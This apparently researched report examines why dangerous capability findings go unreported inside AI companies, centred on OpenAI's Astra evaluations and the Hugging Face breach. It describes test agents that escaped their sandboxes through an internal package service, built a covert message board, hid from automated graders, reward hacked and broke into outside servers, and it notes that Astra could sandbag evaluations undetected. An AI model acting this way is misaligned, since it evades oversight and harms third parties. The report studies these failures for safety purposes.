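# Why dangerous capability findings may go unreported inside AI development teams

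## Dangerous capability tests and the reluctance to pass on bad news

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. Companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests during a model's development and again before its release. A finding is a test result, or something the model does during a test, that suggests the model is more dangerous than its makers assumed. It can protect people only if it gets from the engineer who saw it to someone who can delay, restrict or stop the release.

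Whether a dangerous capability finding gets reported depends partly on ordinary human behaviour. Psychologists have known since 1970 that people pass on bad news less readily than good news. Since about 2000, researchers have studied why staff who know a software project is failing don't tell the executives who could stop it. Little research has looked at this directly inside AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from these older fields and applies only partly to AI companies.

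### What a test looks like, and what a threshold commits a company to

OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, are a good example because the company described them at some length. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for such tests and covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). For each, it defines two capability thresholds, levels of ability at which OpenAI promised in advance to act. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during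 development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

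OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score may overstate its ability, because well-known flaws could have appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the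 machine.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with stronger protections, and that at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities.

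These precautions delayed work and required more computing power. In mid-August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for secure environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves used. Some of the delay had another cause. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, training paused for two weeks after OpenAI's own models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that the limits would also block some of its customers' legitimate defensive work. An evaluator who reports a finding this serious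 is therefore also telling a manager to expect delays, greater computing use and restrictions on customers.

How firmly the threshold bound OpenAI is debatable. The promised halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate standards, and the company specifies those standards itself. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as the finding, paused the work that fell short of them and let the rest continue. It had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, it still described the update as a plan. A threshold of this kind requires a decision and sets a presumption about it, but leaves the company considerable discretion over the outcome.

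People lower down also have discretion in deciding whether a result counts as a finding. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats a one-off result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If the signs are unclear, reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document on legal compliance, describes the last step as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. Since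 a test score seldom settles the question, somebody usually has to argue that a result matters.

### From the evaluator to the executive

Accounts differ on who runs the dangerous capability tests at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers.

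Suppose an evaluator in one of these groups sees a score well above what anyone expected. The evaluator would naturally suspect a mistake, check the set-up and run the test again. If the score holds, the evaluator tells a team lead, who judges whether it is real and how prominently to present it. OpenAI's written rules apply only after that. Under the framework, the results and any observations that affect their interpretation go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, assesses a second report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

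OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so the reviewers report unwelcome conclusions to the people who decide whether to reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. This is sensible because an emergency may require a decision before the group can advise, and the framework includes a fast track for urgent risks. But it makes the group an adviser, whose influence depends on how well informed its members are and how plainly they speak.

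Anthropic has changed what its thresholds mean. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve its present protections, such as automated filters and access controls. It also publishes Risk Reports explaining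 its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. They had to report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the 2026 policy as similar in purpose to the earlier ones.

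The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and places an alert threshold below each, so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and submits it to a governance body for approval. The framework names the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council only as examples of such bodies, so an outsider cannot tell from the text which council would rule on a given finding.

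On paper, then, each company has a process for getting findings to someone with real authority. The process is weakest at the start. OpenAI describes in some detail what happens to a Capabilities Report once it exists, but does not specify who writes it or what the author may leave out. How an odd result is handled before the report is finished depends on the habits of a team under deadline.

### Reporting inside is different from publishing

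This route is separate from what a company tells the public, and OpenAI treats the two differently. Inside the company, it documents the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, with limits on highly sensitive material. It also publishes information about major deployments, but may shorten or redact this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Laws in California and the European Union now add further duties.

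How much a company publishes about a model's dangerous capabilities doesn't show how much its leaders know. A company could have good reasons to publish almost nothing about a model's skill at designing weapons, while its chief executive knows every detail. A report of several hundred pages could omit an evaluator's main worry because the evaluator never mentioned it to the people writing the report. Publishing can help internally, since staff may take more care over a document they know outsiders will read, but the document will still leave out any concern its writers never heard.

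This also limits what the Astra case can prove. OpenAI's posts show that a serious finding reached the company's leadership within days and changed its plans. They do not show who first noticed it or whether anyone hesitated to report it. Outsiders also read mostly about findings that reached leadership, because a finding that a team lead never passed on would not appear in a blog post.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

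In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, of the University of Georgia, published an experiment on how people handle bad news that doesn't concern them. They gave students the job of telling a fellow student about an important telephone call. Some had good news for the other student, and the rest had bad news. Rosen and Tesser observed how much of the message each messenger delivered.

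Messengers with good news tended to say it was good, while those with bad news were more likely to mention the call without saying what sort it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Later writers use "mum effect" for people's general tendency to be more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news.

The students had little to lose by passing on the bad news, since they had not caused it and the listener had no power over their careers. An evaluator at an AI company may be worse placed on both counts, which suggests a stronger effect. But finding bad news is the evaluator's job, and the students had no such duty. The experiment shows that people are reluctant even when almost nothing is at stake, but it doesn't estimate how strong the reluctance would be in a safety team. It also shows that silence can take the form of a partial report,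 since many of the students with bad news said something true but left out the part that mattered.

Research on software projects found the same problem by studying large failures that seemed to take executives by surprise. One of the best documented is CONFIRM, a reservation system meant to combine airline, hotel and car-rental bookings. A subsidiary of American Airlines' parent company began building it in 1988 for a partnership with Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent a Car. The partners abandoned it in 1992, after about three and a half years and $125 million. In a 1994 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Effy Oz described staff who had long doubted the schedule while managers kept assuring the partners that the project was sound. When a consultant delivered an unfavourable assessment, a vice-president suppressed it. Shortly before the project was abandoned, a senior executive of the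 developer admitted in writing that some of the project's managers had not disclosed its true state in time.

Cases like this bothered information systems researchers because they did not quite fit the usual explanation, escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a course of action after evidence has shown that it is failing. That explanation assumes the evidence has reached them. Around 2000, Mark Keil, H. Jeff Smith and their colleagues studied the people lower down who had the evidence, and used the mum effect to explain why they kept it to themselves. Software is especially prone to this problem because a half-built program, unlike a half-built bridge, can look nearly finished in a demonstration, and an executive may be unable to tell the difference without asking the engineers.

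A model's dangerous abilities are at least as hard for executives to see as the problems in a failing software project, and AI teams face the same pressure to meet release dates. The large difference is that bad news in a software project means the product doesn't work, while a dangerous capability evaluation often brings bad news because the model works extremely well. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was both alarming and a technical triumph, so a team could proudly report it to executives without mentioning the danger. The problem can also take longer to surface. A doomed software project becomes obvious when the deadline comes and the team has nothing to deliver, but a company can ship a dangerous model on schedule and learn what it missed only when somebody misuses it.

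### Four places where a finding can stop

A finding can fail to influence the decision at four points after the test, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a confidential hotline doesn't help if nobody has noticed anything to report.

1. Nobody recognises the result as bad news. The elicitation may have been weak, or the team may have taken a real result for a fault in the test. The model may itself be the obstacle: in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade its monitors, OpenAI found, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection. Those tests show an ability, and they are no evidence that the model does this of its own accord.

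2. Someone recognises it and does not report it. This is the mum effect in its plainest form. The person may fear the consequences, expect to be ignored or assume that a colleague has already spoken.

3. Someone reports it in a softened form. Each person who summarises a result for the level above can trim a caveat or choose a milder word, and a project whose engineers are frightened may appear to the board as an amber square on a chart. No one along the way need have told a lie.

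4. The decision-maker hears it and does not act. Researchers of software projects call this the deaf effect. It is the hardest of the four to identify from outside, because an executive who understands a finding, weighs it and accepts the risk has done what the company's rules allow, and on paper that decision can look exactly like one by an executive who never took the warning in.

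## Warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had come across related behaviour twice before, in late May and on 27 June, and both times the tests continued. This is the best-documented case of an internal finding at an AI company that led to no change. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026.

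The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, copies that use software tools to work through a task step by step, in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from other systems. It had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking, because they would have hidden how much the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. They used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

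The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The prototype did most of the damage. Only a small number of employees used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it.

### Late May: a team sees an agent using the message board

The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents came across notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet through Artifactory.

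Around that time, OpenAI wrote, "an internal team observed an agent engage in message board activity". The team also saw instances of "disallowed internet access". OpenAI did not say which team this was, whether it was running the experiment, how it interpreted the behaviour or whom it told. OpenAI described no action by the team, and agents kept using the message board through June.

Acting promptly on the sighting could have made a large difference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. In that account, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting, and the model could read messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI later confirmed that the model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were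 open. It also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of the model's training runs. If someone had closed the message board in early June, the model might have had fewer chances to learn to use one.

### 27 June: an alert, and a test that continues

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep in the research network. A port sweep tries many network connections to find which ones respond, and attackers often start with one. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", according to OpenAI.

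News accounts reported this advice as a decision. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) says the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could go on, and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web) says they "decided" it. If the on-call staff were advising the researchers who ran the evaluation, at least two groups knew about the message board by the end of June. OpenAI did not say who received the advice, why the staff gave it, or whether anyone told a senior manager.

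Two days later, agents were running their own code on Artifactory.

### July: the outage, the breach and the discovery

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused it to fail. After an alert on 5 July, incident responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline the same day. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used and informed JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

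Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the message board. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls this a side effect, because the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed. OpenAI's earlier account made the deletion sound more deliberate. Willison's timeline lists deleting the messages among the repairs, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. Both accounts could be true if the engineers wiped the files without knowing what they were for.

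By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

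At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

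When OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is a fair description of the activity on OpenAI's own network. But the company later explained that this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach, and that nothing on 19 July had pointed to a connection. OpenAI established one only by comparing notes with Hugging Face.

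### Did anyone senior know?

OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Commentators have concluded that the team that saw the board in May never told senior staff, but OpenAI's statement covers only those leaders on those two dates.

OpenAI's statement covers only what the leaders of incident response understood in early July, so it leaves open several possibilities for May. The team may have told nobody. It may have told its own manager, who thought no more of it, or a research leader who had no part in incident response. It may even have filed a report that the incident leaders received but did not understand.

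The wording about June gives stronger evidence that reporting broke down. On-call response staff traced the message board on 27 June, so the leaders responsible for incident response were presumably their superiors. Eight days later, those leaders were investigating a failure of the same service and did not know what the on-call staff had found. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that the company had not been aware of the agents' covert communication at that point, but according to OpenAI's later account, some of its employees had been.

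The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. This is true in the sense that one of its teams had seen the internet access. But the team's knowledge could protect Hugging Face only if it reached someone who would act on it, and the phrase leaves unclear whether that happened.

OpenAI published a technical report and a summary on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it changed this to "should have" and added that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them had contributed to the incident. Yet the summary omits the 27 June alert. The technical report describes the alert in its main text but leaves both early sightings out of the table of key events at the end. The table is supposed to cover technical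 events, which might explain the omission, but it also lists responders' actions on 5, 6, 19 and 20 July. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk also omits both sightings.

Outside investigators could not fill the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour, but limited the review to 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period began after both missed chances. OpenAI said it was still examining the practices that shaped its response.

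### Why nobody may have recognised the bad news

A finding can go unreported because the people who first see it don't recognise it as bad news. Several features of OpenAI's testing made this mistake easy.

Strange behaviour was common. Models often reward hack, earning credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI described fighting this as a constant effort and wrote that most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. An agent that went online to look for a missing file would have looked like this familiar kind of cheating. Broken tasks were also common, because at the scale of OpenAI's training some tasks always lack a file or a working tool. Someone who saw an agent asking around for a file could reasonably have concluded that the task needed fixing and given little thought to the agent.

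Communication between agents was not alarming in itself either. OpenAI trains its models to message each other through an official tool, which some agents are supposed to use. Some training runs also had limited internet access. An observer had to know the rules for a particular run to see that an agent had broken them.

It therefore matters whether the team understood in May that the internet access was disallowed. OpenAI used the word "disallowed" in August, after a long investigation. If the team already thought so in May, its members saw an agent break out of its restrictions and did nothing about it, or at least nothing that OpenAI thought worth recording. If the investigators supplied the word later, the team may have seen only an agent using the internet.

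Attacks are hard to recognize as a warning sign during a cybersecurity test, because the test is meant to produce them. A port sweep that would suggest an intruder in most offices suggests that the test is working when it comes from a machine running a hacking test. Security staff normally investigate an alert to find out who is responsible, and on 27 June they found that it was one of OpenAI's own evaluations. That would have ruled out a criminal or a foreign government, and it may have seemed to settle the matter. But it was more important to find out what the agents were attacking. They were supposed to attack the practice targets inside the test, and they were moving through the network around it.

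Understanding the sighting also took two kinds of expertise. A security engineer could see that the flaw in Artifactory needed fixing without asking why so many separate agents had learned to use it. A researcher who studies how models behave might have asked that question, but might not have known how much of the network the agents could reach. OpenAI recalled in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later saw that the models had turned to forbidden methods to solve hard tasks. Its staff could easily have misread the June sighting in the same way.

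Staff also had no clear rule to follow. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it didn't start defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, or who may stop a run, until after the breach. The capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework cover what the company must do once it judges a model to be dangerous enough, but not what an on-call engineer looking at a port sweep should do in the next hour.

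This was unfortunate, because the agents' behaviour was better evidence of their ability than a test score would have been. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. A researcher looking only at the scores would have seen a model failing more than a fifth of the test, while some of the agents stuck on those tasks were getting past the company's defences. The escape was itself a dangerous capability finding, but it appeared in network logs and the agents' working notes, where nobody was looking for results.

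### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a group can gradually stop recognizing warnings. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after years of trouble with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A seal failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

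Engineers had first found heat damage to a seal after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a sufficient margin of safety and carried on flying. More damage followed on later flights, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. Eventually engineers treated the damage as normal, though they had originally classed it as a fault under their own standards. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

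Vaughan found that the engineers had recorded the damage and discussed it in formal reviews, where everyone accepted it as a known risk. She rejected the popular explanation that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The warnings had little force, she explained, because reassuring evidence often followed a worrying result, many of the signs were weak on their own, and some came so often that people took them for routine.

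Parts of this fit OpenAI well. Its researchers had seen reward hacking for a decade, patched most of the cases they found, and seldom seen one do harm outside the company. Agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory on 20 April, left their first message on 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. Staff noticed no damage from any of this. On 26 June agents took over an important internal service. The company discovered this on 5 July, repaired the service and resumed testing within two days. Someone who had watched all this might well have come to see escapes as a nuisance that engineers could patch.

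But OpenAI has not shown that any one person watched all of it. At NASA, largely the same group of engineers examined the seals flight after flight and revised its idea of what was acceptable. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May may never have spoken to the responders who rediscovered it in June. If so, each group was seeing the behaviour for the first time, and the earlier episodes could not have dulled its reaction. The problem would instead have been that nobody at the company connected the sightings. Normalization of deviance better explains why OpenAI's researchers in general were relaxed about models that cheat than why these two sightings led nowhere.

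### Misjudgement, missing rules or silence

There are three possible explanations for what happened in May and June. Staff may have honestly misjudged how serious the behaviour was. They may have lacked rules for handling it. Or they may have sensed that it was serious and kept quiet, as the mum effect predicts. These explanations can overlap, but they require different remedies.

The June decision looks most like an honest mistake. The responders investigated the alert, correctly identified its source and considered whether to stop the run. Their later responses also suggest that they were willing to act. On 5 July, when they found signs of an ordinary break-in, OpenAI took an important service offline within hours. On 19 July they again traced an alert to ExploitGym, and this time they stopped the runs the same day. By then they had already dealt with one takeover of the service, and the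 new alert concerned misuse of accounts, which any security engineer would recognise as serious. Staff seem to have responded much more strongly to evidence that resembled a normal intrusion than to evidence that agents were talking to each other.

The agents mostly tried to hide from the automated graders and did not make themselves especially hard for people to see. This makes it more likely that the responders in June misjudged what they saw, and less likely that they were deceived.

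The decision about whether to stop the run fell to on-call staff because no rule covered it. People on call deal with problems at short notice and usually know less about an experiment than the researchers who designed it. Without a rule, anyone who wanted to stop the run had to justify the interruption, while nobody had to justify letting it continue. But the lack of a rule does not fully explain why the news did not reach the leaders, since staff could have told a manager that the test agents had built themselves a message board without a written procedure for doing so. The leaders had still not heard about it eight days later, which suggests that either the responders did not find it remarkable or people had some reason to hold back.

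There is little evidence that staff deliberately stayed silent. The leaders' ignorance in July is equally consistent with staff withholding concerns and with staff seeing nothing worth reporting. Some employees were certainly willing to raise concerns about testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier about poor monitoring.

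Later events give more direct evidence of fear. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported their claim, made in a letter, that the company's statements about the firings were making current employees "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. In the letter, the three also said they wanted to defend an open culture that OpenAI had prized in the past. Even if they were right about October, the letter is weak evidence of what a different team was thinking in May, and its praise for the earlier culture is slight evidence against the idea that staff were keeping silent then.

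The May sighting is harder to explain because OpenAI has published so little about it. A few of the team's internal messages could settle the question. If team members described the agent as another reward hack, that would point to a mistake. If they asked whose job it was to deal with it, that would point to missing rules. If someone wrote that it looked bad but that this was a poor week to raise it, that would suggest staff knowingly kept quiet. OpenAI has not published its staff's private notes from the period, though it has published many of the agents'.

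The mum effect can explain silence only if people think the news is bad. A responder who believed the agents were behaving fairly normally needed a clearer idea of what to look for, or a colleague from another team who would have been alarmed.

### What hindsight adds

Readers of the timeline know how it ends, which makes the early signs look clearer than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible ending had been. Before asking, he told some groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different ending. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The ending they heard also affected which facts in the account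 they considered relevant.

Hindsight can also distort how significant the message board seemed in May, when the team saw "an agent" using it. By mid-July, the board had about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, according to METR and Redwood Research, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. It is hard to picture the one agent seen in May without thinking of the hundreds that came later. The team must also have seen many other oddities that spring that led to nothing, and a report about a disaster leaves these out. Without knowing how many there were, an outsider cannot judge how much the message board stood out.

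An earlier warning might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI wrote only that early signals could have led to an earlier response, although the headline in The Next Web suggested the company had said a warning would have prevented the breach. On 27 June, staff were considering whether to stop one evaluation run, but stopping it might have left other agents free to use the same service. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, the agents got around the repairs within about a day of restarting. Reporting the news to senior staff would have helped most if it had led someone to ask why agents in separate tests were cooperating, and to keep the evaluations off until they knew.

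The June decision should be judged by what staff knew on 27 June, and by that standard it looks poor even without the breach. They knew that the agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended and were using an internal service to move through the network. Pausing one run would have lost some time and computing power, while nobody could say how far the agents might get if it continued. That was enough reason to tell a senior security manager, even if staff could not foresee an attack on another company. The May sighting can't be judged in the same way until OpenAI explains what the team saw.

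A company may also use hindsight as a defence. OpenAI introduced its admission in both documents with the words "with the benefit of hindsight", which suggests that the problem could not be seen at the time. But by OpenAI's own account, one team had seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the breach, and responders had traced it two weeks before. OpenAI also wrote that its newer system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably a real improvement, since the older version was not running on these evaluations, but it would have given the company far less time than the people who first saw the behaviour did.

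### How incidents at other companies came to light

Models from companies other than OpenAI also attacked real systems during tests in 2026. Axios noted in August that Anthropic and Meta had reported such cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

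All these disclosures came after OpenAI's on 21 July, probably in part because OpenAI's announcement gave other companies a reason to search their old records and showed them what to look for. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) also presents the other companies' announcements as following from OpenAI's. But the dates show only when each company spoke publicly, not when an employee first noticed something odd. A sighting like the one at OpenAI in May could have preceded any of the disclosures.

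The situation was even more misleading for staff in Anthropic's four cases than for OpenAI's responders. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. An evaluator who believed in the simulation would have thought the model was breaking into an imaginary company, which is what a successful result looks like. To recognise that the break-in was real, the evaluator first had to doubt that the test was set up correctly. In a separate case, the problem was reported by testers working for the British government, who did not depend on Anthropic for their jobs.

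OpenAI also found more incidents once it began searching. By 28 July, its review had found four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more from other evaluations. Such a review can be thorough because the logs record what agents did, even if nobody found it interesting at the time. But someone has to order the review, and OpenAI did so only after the breach.

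*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes another case, in which two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits on a German wiki by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew about the incident, which dated from May, but had not disclosed it. Fortune (2026) compared the agents' use of the wiki to the message board in the Hugging Face case. It is unclear which OpenAI employees knew about the incident, or whether any of them connected it with what a team had seen inside the company the same month.

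Hugging Face, the two researchers and the British testers could all notice something because the models' actions reached places they were watching. Many dangerous capability findings have no such visible effects outside the company. If a model gives unusually good answers in a test about making a biological weapon, there is no intrusion or strange website edit for outsiders to notice. The evaluator who reads those answers may be the only person able to raise the alarm.

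## How a person decides whether to report

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model's answers are much better than anyone expected. Only the evaluator has read them. Researchers who study failing software projects usually describe the decision to report a problem as a series of steps, and a person can stop at any of them.

Software researchers borrowed the steps from research on whistleblowing. In that field, whistleblowing includes telling a manager inside the organisation as well as a regulator or a newspaper. Strictly, the term applies only to wrongdoing, but software researchers extended it to any bad news about a project.

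### From noticing to telling

The steps go back to the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied in the 1960s why witnesses to an emergency often do nothing. In one experiment, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could also hear it. Latané and Darley argued that bystanders help only if they notice the event, see it as an emergency and take responsibility for it.

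In 1985 Janelle Dozier and Marcia Miceli applied this idea to employees who discover wrongdoing at work. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the version that software researchers use:

1. The person becomes aware of a problem.
2. The person judges that someone ought to report it.
3. The person feels personally responsible for reporting it.
4. The person becomes willing to report it.

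People can miss a dangerous capability because weak elicitation hides it, or because they mistake alarming behaviour for ordinary cheating, as OpenAI's staff may have done in May 2026.

Someone who believes the result may still decide it doesn't need reporting, and a fixed threshold makes this easier. Suppose a company treats a score of 60% on some test as a warning sign, and the new model scores 55%. The evaluator can record the score without flagging it, even if the previous model scored only 20%. Or the evaluator may think that filters on the released product will deal with the danger, or that a later study by experts will determine whether the model is dangerous.

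Latané and Darley's experiment applies most directly to the sense of responsibility. If one person wrote the questions, another ran the model and a dozen colleagues can see the scores on a shared page, each can assume that someone else has raised the matter. A formal process can add to this, because an evaluator who knows that a panel of senior staff will review the model may leave it to whoever writes the panel's report to raise the concern.

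An evaluator whose job is to look for danger may still not report it. Park cites a 2001 study by Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, which found that information systems auditors were often reluctant to report bad news about a project, even though their role includes watching for such trouble.

A person can also accept a duty to report and not act on it. The evaluator may not want to annoy a manager two days before a launch, or to look foolish if the result turns out to be a bug. Delay is especially tempting because running a test once more is easy to justify. An evaluator who keeps rerunning it until after the release has in effect withheld the finding without deciding to.

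### Experiments with invented projects

Software researchers have tested the steps mainly with vignette experiments, in which different people read slightly different versions of a situation and say what they would do. The researchers then compare the answers.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage would follow if nobody reported a project's troubles, and how badly people on the project had behaved. They found some differences between reporting inside the company and reporting outside it. According to Park, their model explained 24% of the variation in willingness to report, so most of the variation came from things they had not measured.

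A dangerous capability finding often involves no misconduct. A model can turn out to be good at hacking without anybody having lied or broken a rule. If people report partly because a colleague's misconduct offends them, an evaluator with such a finding will usually lack that motive.

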